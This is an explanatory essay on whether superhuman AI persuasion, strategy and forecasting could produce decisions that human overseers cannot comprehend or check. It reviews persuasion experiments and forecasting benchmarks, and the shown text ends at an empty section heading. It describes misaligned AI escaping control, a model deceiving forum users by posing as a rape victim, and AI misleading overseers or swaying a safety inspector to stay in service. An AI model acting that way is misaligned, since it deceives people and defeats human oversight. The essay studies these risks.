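# Why superhuman AI persuasion, strategy and invention could produce decisions that humans cannot comprehend

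## What is the claim, and what does it mean not to comprehend a decision?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the current term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, describes Bostrom's superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas.

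Since September 2026 the word has also had a looser official sense. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order binds only the executive branch, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The government's term covers even ordinary chatbots, so this section uses Bostrom's narrower sense, which excludes them.

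The claim is that if AI systems became much better than people at persuasion, planning and inventing technology, they would make or recommend decisions that people can neither follow nor evaluate. Ministers, boards and engineers would still sign off on these decisions, but their approval would no longer show that anyone had checked them, so human oversight would become a formality. Much of the writing on superintelligence concerns machines that escape or attack, but this worry also applies to machines that only give advice.

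In this claim, a "decision" is any choice an AI system makes or recommends that people act on, such as a plan, a design, a piece of advice or a forecast that shapes policy. The overseer is the person or institution with the authority to approve, reject or reverse the decision.

### Six superpowers, of which three bear on oversight

Bostrom's book contains a list of six "cognitive superpowers", the abilities that he thought would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for an online reading group, sets out what each would be for:

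- Intelligence amplification: raising the system's own intelligence.
- Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: escaping human control, winning support and getting people to act as the system wants.
- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
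- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the rest.

Strategizing, technology research and social manipulation are the capabilities that matter for an overseer who still has to approve or reject what the AI proposes. Strategizing and technology research produce the plans and designs the overseer must judge, and social manipulation affects what the overseer thinks of them. Hacking bypasses the overseer. Intelligence amplification and economic productivity provide more intelligence and money, which make the same problem larger.

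Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The claim about oversight requires much less. A town council that asks an AI system for a flood plan cannot properly evaluate the plan if the system is more capable than the council and whatever experts it can hire. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argued that an AI system need only be superhuman in the few abilities crucial to a given harm, so the fact that intelligence has many dimensions does not refute the claim. One ability may also help a system develop others. Grace's summary gives the example of a system that uses its skill in AI research to build the social skills it lacks.

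In a review of Bostrom that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a superintelligence and humans to that between a man and a mouse, and Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but have not taken control of other species. Davis's doubt also applies to advice. If a much more intelligent AI made only slightly better choices, people would have little reason to act on choices they could not understand.

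### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim runs:

1. AI systems come to surpass people at persuasion, strategy and invention.
2. Once they do, the better choice often depends on reasons that people lack and cannot acquire in time.
3. People have no other reliable way to evaluate such choices.
4. People act on them all the same.

The overseer still has the authority to approve, reject or reverse a decision, but their approval no longer depends on whether the decision is good.

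Each premise needs different evidence. Testing whether AI systems will surpass people means asking how they already compare with people at persuading, planning, forecasting and inventing, and how much room there is above human ability. The premise about missing reasons requires an explanation of why a good decision might be impossible for people to follow, and not just tedious. Whether people could evaluate the choice some other way depends on whether checking a decision is easier than making it, and on how well people judge AI work that exceeds their own skill. The premise that people will act anyway raises the question of what human approval is worth when the approver has to defer, which here means accepting a decision because of its source and not because of an assessment of its merits.

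The argument probably depends most on the third premise. People already act every day on decisions they could not explain. Patients take pills without understanding the pharmacology, and this is mostly fine because somebody tested the drug in a trial, which did not require anyone to understand the molecule completely. If an equivalent test exists for AI decisions, it may not matter much that people cannot understand the reasons for them.

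The fourth premise can hold even when everyone behaves sensibly, as the managers do in an example from Sotala. An AI system officially only advises a corporation, but it is in practice in charge because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Competition also gives people a reason to rely on AI. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that each advance in automation gives such an advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

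The four premises do not imply that the decisions will be bad. A system that pursues the aims its users intended might give excellent advice that nobody understands. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, might give advice that looks exactly the same. If the argument succeeds, overseers cannot tell these cases apart. Showing that this would lead to a takeover or some other catastrophe requires further argument.

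### Strategy and invention change the question, persuasion changes the judge

A strategic decision is hard to judge because its merits depend on how events could unfold, such as how a rival responds and what happens if prices then fall. These possibilities branch into more combinations than a person can hold in mind. With an invention, the difficulty is more often that the design works because of a fact the overseer doesn't know, and perhaps no human does. In both cases, the overseer's judgement is as good as before, but the decision is too hard for them to evaluate.

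Persuasion, which is changing what someone believes or does through communication, can make an overseer think better of a plan without any change to the plan itself. Manipulation, which is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement, is the obvious danger, though perhaps not the only one. An overseer who cannot follow a plan will naturally ask the system to explain it. If the system is a much better persuader than any human, the overseer's feeling of having understood the explanation is no longer good evidence that the plan is sound, because the system could presumably produce that feeling for a bad plan too.

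Good's old essay hints at this difficulty. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then depend on the machine itself to tell them how to oversee it.

Superhuman persuasion could also help people understand decisions. A system that explains very well might help people grasp reasons they would otherwise have missed, and if it were honest, they could follow more decisions. Superhuman persuasion therefore does not straightforwardly support the claim. How much an overseer should welcome more powerful explanations depends on whether the system is honest, which is one of the things the overseer is trying to find out.

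### Predicting, following, evaluating, and waiting to see

Not comprehending an AI system's decision can mean being unable to predict it, follow it or evaluate it. Predicting a decision means saying beforehand what the system will choose. Following it means understanding the reasons that make it good or bad. Evaluating it means reliably telling whether it is good, with or without understanding those reasons. Someone who can do none of these can still wait and judge the decision by its results.

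A novice playing against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any grandmaster, cannot predict its next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. (Arbital is an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.) Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. So when Deep Blue's programmers built something that played better than they did, they lost the ability to foresee its moves.

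Now suppose the engine gives up a rook. The novice does not follow this decision either, because they see only the lost rook, and the reason for giving it up may be a position ten moves later.

The novice can evaluate the rook sacrifice in one sense: they should bet that it is a good move, and would nearly always win. But they would be relying entirely on their judgment of the player, without being able to judge the move itself. If someone secretly replaced the player with an engine built to lose, the novice would take quite a while to notice that its sacrifices were bad.

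Checkmate shows that the engine won, but not that the rook sacrifice was right, because an engine this strong could probably have won after a weaker move too. Even so, decisions are easier to judge by their results in chess than in government. A chess game ends within the hour, losing does no harm, and the players can play again. A government that adopts an AI system's plan for its pension system can try it only once, and may wait thirty years for the result.

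The novice can still be nearly certain who will win. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an online explainer, describes this state of mind as knowing that the other player's choices will lead to a win without knowing what those choices will be or how they will lead to it.

Arbital supports this with a thought experiment in which a chess novice assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. If there are 20 moves and the novice has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, 5% each is a well-calibrated answer. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the novice's probabilities. The novice therefore has the same expectations of both machines on any single turn, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue, which plays like a novice moving at random, to lose.

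The two machines also differ in what a surprise means. Suppose that Deep Blue plays a move $z$ that the novice thought unlikely. Deep Blue chooses the move with the highest expected value by its own estimate, so the novice learns that

$$EU[z] > EU[y] \text{ for every other legal move } y,$$

and should conclude that $z$ is better than it looked and that the game will go worse than feared. When RandomBlue plays a move that the novice thought unlikely because it looked bad, it probably is bad, and the novice should cheer up.

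How an overseer should interpret a bizarre recommendation depends on the AI system's capability and aims. If the system is highly capable and shares the overseer's aims, the strangeness is weak evidence that it found something people missed. If the system is less capable than people believe, the strangeness suggests a mistake. If it is capable but misaligned, the recommendation may be excellent for some purpose other than the overseer's. A novice watching Deep Blue play chess doesn't have to wonder about its aims, because everyone knows it is built to win.

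### From Vinge's wall to Yudkowsky's air conditioner

The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital reproduces his account of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as such a character to say what it would think of. Vinge extended the point to history in a 1993 essay, first given as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be a moment when "our old models must be discarded", and that science-fiction writers were already running into "an opaque wall across the future".

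Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity, which bears on what "cannot follow" might mean. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind running very fast. Strong superhumanity is something more, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. As an illustration, he doubted that a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would produce one human insight even after a thousand years of experience. An overseer with enough time could presumably grasp each of a weakly superhuman system's reasons, but extra time might not help with a strongly superhuman system.

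Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written on these risks since the early 2000s, made the idea narrower and more usable. Arbital defines "Vingean uncertainty" as the state in which we become less confident of a system's exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. It explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours. In a simple, closed game, people may already know the best play, in which case the uncertainty does not arise because no machine can find a better one.

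Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls a system cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easily containable off it, since the novice knows the program won't reach out and knock over the pieces. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but Yudkowsky points out that a system less competent than a human overall could also surprise us by searching a part of the possibilities that humans handle badly. So failing to understand an AI decision is not, by itself, evidence that the decision is clever.

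In its strong form, uncontainability means that the system uses facts we don't have, so we would not recognise its strategy as good even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century. They would have understood cooling a house by running river water over its walls, but they could not have seen from the sketch why an air conditioner should work.

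The example comes with a condition that is easy to miss: nobody runs the machine for them or explains it. Switch it on and they can feel the cold air. They still couldn't have predicted the design, and they still don't follow it, but they can now evaluate it, at least as a way of cooling a room. (Whether the refrigerant is poisonous is another matter, and they would not think to ask.)

So people can sometimes evaluate a decision they could not have predicted. In chess, for example, when an engine reports mate in two, a novice who would never have found the first move can check by hand that every legal reply leads to checkmate. People can also predict a decision without being able to evaluate it. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its computations on paper. In principle they could, but they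 would have no better idea of why the moves were good.

People who approve an AI system, and not just one of its outputs, must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. Arbital makes the same point about any agent that builds a smarter successor. The agent has to base its approval on a general belief about how the successor chooses. Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for such a belief because they wrote the rule the program used to rank positions.

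### Where the disagreement lies

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a large gap between human and superintelligent ability. In their view, as Brundage reports it, a village idiot is closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think that human limits matter little in most real tasks. AI Impacts, a research group, offers support from chaos theory, arguing that where tiny uncertainties grow quickly, no intelligence can predict well, so the ceiling on skill is low. If this view is right, the argument that AI could produce incomprehensible decisions fails at its first premise for many decisions, though perhaps not equally for persuasion, strategy and invention.

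A third camp accepts the gap but thinks that checking will keep pace with it. In his essay, Vinge attributes an early version of this view to Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, who held that people could confine superhuman devices and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is impractical, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers will find a way out. His reply does not address whether people could competently examine the results if confinement worked. According to the third premise, they could not.

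The most radical objection comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that humans could eventually understand anything that can be understood at all.

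## Can AI systems persuade people better than people can?

The argument's first premise is that AI systems will surpass people at persuasion, strategy and invention. Persuasion is probably the easiest of these to test. Researchers can have a person and an AI system argue for the same position with different strangers, then measure which strangers changed their minds more.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, humans or AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funded the research. The team preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before collecting any data,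 so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

### Debaters and canvassers against chatbots

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A web application then connected them at random to a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The two exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant then rated their agreement again.

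A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. People's ratings can drift when they answer the same question twice, whatever happens in between, so the researchers counted only the shift beyond the control group's as persuasion. They report persuasion in percentage points (pp), which here are points on the 0–100 scale.

The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found that this changes attitudes most.

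The human persuaders came from four groups. The lay people were workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers also held a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers to find out whether some ordinary people are unusually persuasive, and invited roughly the best tenth to form a second group. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten issues by vote, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

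| Human persuaders | Basic pay | Preparation | Shift beyond control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 lay people | £12 an hour | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
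| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

In every group except the lay people, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus averaged a little over £8 and was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

The AI systems shifted people's views by about 13 percentage points on average, more than any of the human groups did. To check whether any individual matched the AI systems, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The most persuasive, a debater, fell 4 percentage points short of the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

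Participants lose nothing by moving a slider to report a changed opinion, so the fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers were familiar with the cause, as their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control chat, conversations with canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, and conversations with the AI raised them by 21.3 percentage points. The difference of 14.7 percentage points is about 15 pence per participant.

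### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

Hackenburg and colleagues next tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which may be chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. (The 4.6 pp in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.)

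The other approach was to limit the AI to the length and speed of human replies. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and taken less than a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The constrained AI also made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation compared with about 37 for the unconstrained AI. The researchers counted these claims using an automated fact-checker, which picked them out of the persuaders' messages and looked them up on the web. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

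This doesn't quite prove that the number of claims made the difference, because the constraint also changed length and speed, and the researchers didn't randomise the number of claims separately. They also can't say why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The rules may also have put the humans at a disadvantage, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so canvassers could not paste in prepared paragraphs.

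An earlier study, which Hackenburg and another team published in *Science* in 2025, supports the same conclusion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes it as probably the largest public study of its kind, with more than 42,000 British participants and 19 language models. The team compared eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. According to The Decoder, models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given only a basic prompt, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 percentage point.

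The result for tailoring matters because many people fear that a superhumanly persuasive machine will find the particular words that sway each person. The models in these experiments instead outperformed people by drawing on a great deal of information and writing very quickly.

The 2025 study also suggests that a system doesn't have to be very capable overall to be persuasive. The Decoder reports that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its persuasiveness by only about 1.6 percentage points. After training specifically for persuasion, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, could be as convincing as the much larger GPT-4o. A system could therefore be highly persuasive while remaining mediocre at strategy and invention, the other abilities in the argument's first premise.

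### False claims work about as well as true ones

The most persuasive models in the 2025 study were also among the least accurate. Telling GPT-4o to supply a lot of information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the humans.

The participants hardly noticed the false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and their answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate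 claims.

According to Simon, honest persuasion differs from manipulation because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. The AI systems in these experiments nominally met this standard by offering facts and arguments, but participants who cannot tell which facts are false can't inspect those reasons well. A model that makes up a statistic also deceives them, even if nobody told it to lie.

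An overseer who asks an AI system to justify a plan is in a similar position. The system can reply with dozens of factual claims, and if the overseer reacts as the participants did, more claims will make the plan look better whether or not they are true. A long, detailed justification would then be weak evidence that the plan is good.

Overseers do have advantages that the participants lacked, such as staff and several days to check what the system told them. Checking works well for claims about the past, which the researchers' own fact-checker could look up on the web, but less well for claims that a new plan depends on. If an AI system tells a minister that a rival government will back down after six weeks of sanctions, the minister's staff can't confirm that by looking it up.

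Knowing the subject may reduce the AI's lead over human persuaders, which was 5.4 percentage points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones. The difference is small, but even well-informed members of the public know far less than specialists.

An overseer could also insist on short answers, since the AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to about 50 words a message. But it was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and 50 words may be too few to give the reasons the overseer needs to understand the decision.

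A persuasive AI system isn't necessarily harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who talk to one may end up better informed if its claims are accurate. They also conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mainly on the companies that build and deploy it.

### Why older studies found a draw

A year earlier, however, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no difference between language models and human persuaders. It pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which was not statistically significant.

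The results varied widely around that average, and the studies differed in format and in the models they tested. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, and in five of those seven the message came from a GPT-3-generation model. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the studies found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more persuasive than human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed.

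Newer models in live conversation may persuade better than people, while older models with one-off messages only match them, but the evidence is inconclusive. The 2025 study in *Science* supports the part about conversation, since it found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than static messages. Hölbling and colleagues tested both model and format, and neither was statistically significant by itself, although model, format and topic together explained most of the variation. They had only twelve comparisons, too few to expect a clear answer.

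The change of medium may also explain why AI did not clearly outperform humans in a more recent study. Metronieuws' *Onderzoek* (2026), a Dutch news report, describes the University of Cambridge study, in which two groups discussed immigration with an AI model, a third watched a video of a human making the case, and a fourth watched a neutral video. The chatbots and the human video both persuaded people, with no significant difference between them, so a human on video might be as persuasive as a chatbot. A single recording can also reach millions of people, while each of them would have to start a conversation with a chatbot.

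Other researchers tested whether chatbots could move voters during real elections, without comparing them with human persuaders. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US presidential election. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition supporters by as much as 10 points. About one in ten participants in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Here too, chatbots instructed to avoid facts were much less persuasive.

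David Rand, a senior author on the election research, cautioned that voting intentions are not votes. Still, many participants changed their minds even though they knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. This suggests that people may not discount an argument just because they know a machine wrote it.

### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their four experiments to answer the questions again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people did so, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four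 and a half months.

The 1.9 percentage point effect that remained after ten months is small, but it is some evidence that participants weren't merely telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because such politeness would probably not last that long. The follow-up was not preregistered, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results.

How much the decay matters depends on when people act. If a campaign persuaded voters in January, little of the effect would remain by a November election. But an overseer may sign a decision the same afternoon an AI system explains it, when the effect is strongest. If the decision is hard to reverse, it won't matter much that the overseer later becomes less convinced. A waiting period before signing might help, provided the overseer doesn't keep talking to the same system during it. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question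 whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

### Does any of this happen outside the laboratory?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI systems persuade people better than expert humans do in experiments, but denies that this carries over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. If the models were really superhuman persuaders, we should expect to see the results, and Tadepalli sees no evidence of them.

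Simon similarly thinks that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are paying attention. The experimenters paid people to sit through the conversation, but a campaign has to reach voters by itself, which shrinks AI's advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving roughly a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but it falls far short of being able to control what voters think.

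*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, holding people's attention and founding new ideologies. By this standard, Linch places current systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional, giving more weight to AI's modest visible influence on the world than to the experiments. Linch also objects that the donation result involved fractions of a pound and may not generalise to larger gifts.

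Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a £1 donation is low-stakes and that their participants had volunteered for online studies and were talking to strangers. People often take advice from friends or their doctor, and an AI system that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone they already trust.

These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will soon swing elections, but much weaker reasons to doubt that an AI system could sway an overseer, whose position differs from a voter's on most of the points in dispute. The system doesn't need to win the overseer's attention, because reading its case is part of the overseer's job. It may need to persuade only the few people who must approve a decision, rather than millions. If it has given the overseer good advice for two years, it may now have the advantage of being a trusted source. The objection about stakes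 still applies, because far more depends on approving a power station than on giving away 15 pence.

Some evidence also suggests that laboratory tests understate what the models can do. Linch compares two measurements of GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, they placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later posted its arguments on the forum without telling the users, and it reached about the 98th percentile. The two figures measure different things, because the contractors judged the quality of the arguments while the forum's users decided whether they had changed their minds. In the Zurich study the model also lied freely, for example by posing as a rape victim. Linch considers that study unethical but more realistic, since anyone who uses AI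 for illegitimate persuasion will probably lie too.

Another reply is that a single chat is the wrong thing to measure. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, describes an AI system that also influences a person's close allies and constituents and the information they see. People rarely hold on to a view when many of those they trust have abandoned it. No experiment supports this argument, and it assumes a system with far more reach than a chatbot in a browser window. But human lobbyists often work this way, and they seldom rely on one meeting with a minister.

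The lack of evidence that Tadepalli points to probably counts for less than a flat "no" suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Researchers would struggle to measure the effect of an open campaign, and the people running a covert one would try to hide it. Even so, if AI persuasion were as powerful outside the laboratory as "superhuman" implies, some of its users would presumably be winning conspicuously by now.

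### The test nobody has run

None of these experiments resembles an AI system trying to get its own plan past an overseer. The researchers assigned the models their positions, so the models had nothing to gain from winning. The participants had no duty to resist and no responsibility for the consequences, and most conversations lasted no more than 15 minutes. In the donation experiment, participants gave up at most part of a £1 bonus. That makes it a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

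Suppose a safety inspector has to decide whether a misaligned AI system should stay in service. The inspector's job is to doubt what the system tells them, and they may deal with it every week for months. Experiments on oversight, in which AI systems have misled human judges, come closer to this case but don't include months of repeated contact. The inspector's training and suspicion might make them much harder to persuade than a study participant recruited through Prolific. But the system would have months to learn which arguments the inspector accepts, and a reason to use them.

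## Can AI systems plan and forecast better than people?

Strategy is harder to test than persuasion because researchers can't have an AI system and a foreign minister steer the same country through the same crisis. They have to test parts of strategy instead.

An AI system might be excellent at predicting events and poor at choosing among options, outwitting opponents who conceal information, or carrying out a long plan. A carmaker deciding whether to build a factory abroad needs all four skills. It has to predict what cars will sell for in three years, compare building the factory with alternatives such as licensing its design to a local firm, compete with rivals that hide their plans, and, if it goes ahead, keep the project on course through years of delays.

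### The summer a bot won the Metaculus Cup

The best evidence is about predicting events, because forecasting websites have tracked the accuracy of forecasts for years. Users of Metaculus, one of the largest, give probabilities for future events, and the site scores them once the outcome is known. Its seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to people and AI systems.

In the Cup that ended in September 2026, hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AI systems came first, second and fifth, and Hindustan Times reports that no AI had won before. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

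Most of these bots are ordinary language models inside a program that typically has them split a question into parts, search for news on each, make several forecasts and combine them. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes speed as the bots' main advantage. A model can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

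As with persuasion, the advantage seems to come from processing a lot of information quickly. This looks more like what Vinge called weak superhumanity than strong superhumanity, so an overseer with a free week could presumably retrace the forecast. Speed helps less when the information is only a series of numbers, such as monthly sales. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate such series better than specialised forecasting models.

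One Cup is weak evidence of superior skill, because it has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Perhaps good forecasting now takes little time or money, or perhaps Liang was also lucky.

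### A tie with people who forecast two years ago

Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, are a tougher comparison. In one study, they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test with 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. FRI generates half of the questions from data series such as inflation rates and share prices, and takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

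ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, adjusted for how hard each question is. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the basic score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Extending the trend, they expected AI to catch up in November 2026.

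AI may have caught up earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, a British startup, and from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

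"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the other companies' systems, the figure was 14–16%.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the finding. Its main objection is that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and did little updating, although they normally rely heavily on both discussion and updating. FRI had acknowledged that its comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

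Good Judgment also suspects entrants of copying. ForecastBench shows them the current market price for each market question, and that price is a forecast. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Its good score mostly reflected the skill of the people trading in those markets.

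But GPT-4.5 wasn't one of the systems behind the July claim. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, calculates that an entrant who copied every price it was shown would score 70.9 on the benchmark's newer index, where higher is better. Superforecasters, who had also seen market prices, scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying can't fully explain Cassi's result. The objection does apply to much of the leaderboard, since 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None of the 527, including Cassi's, clearly beat the market once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

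A strategist needs to know when the consensus is wrong, and Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system failed to do this. The system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, and its written reasoning showed that it relied on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, Good Judgment's superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but this is one favourable example chosen by a company that competes with AI forecasters.

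### Ten professionals against ten bots

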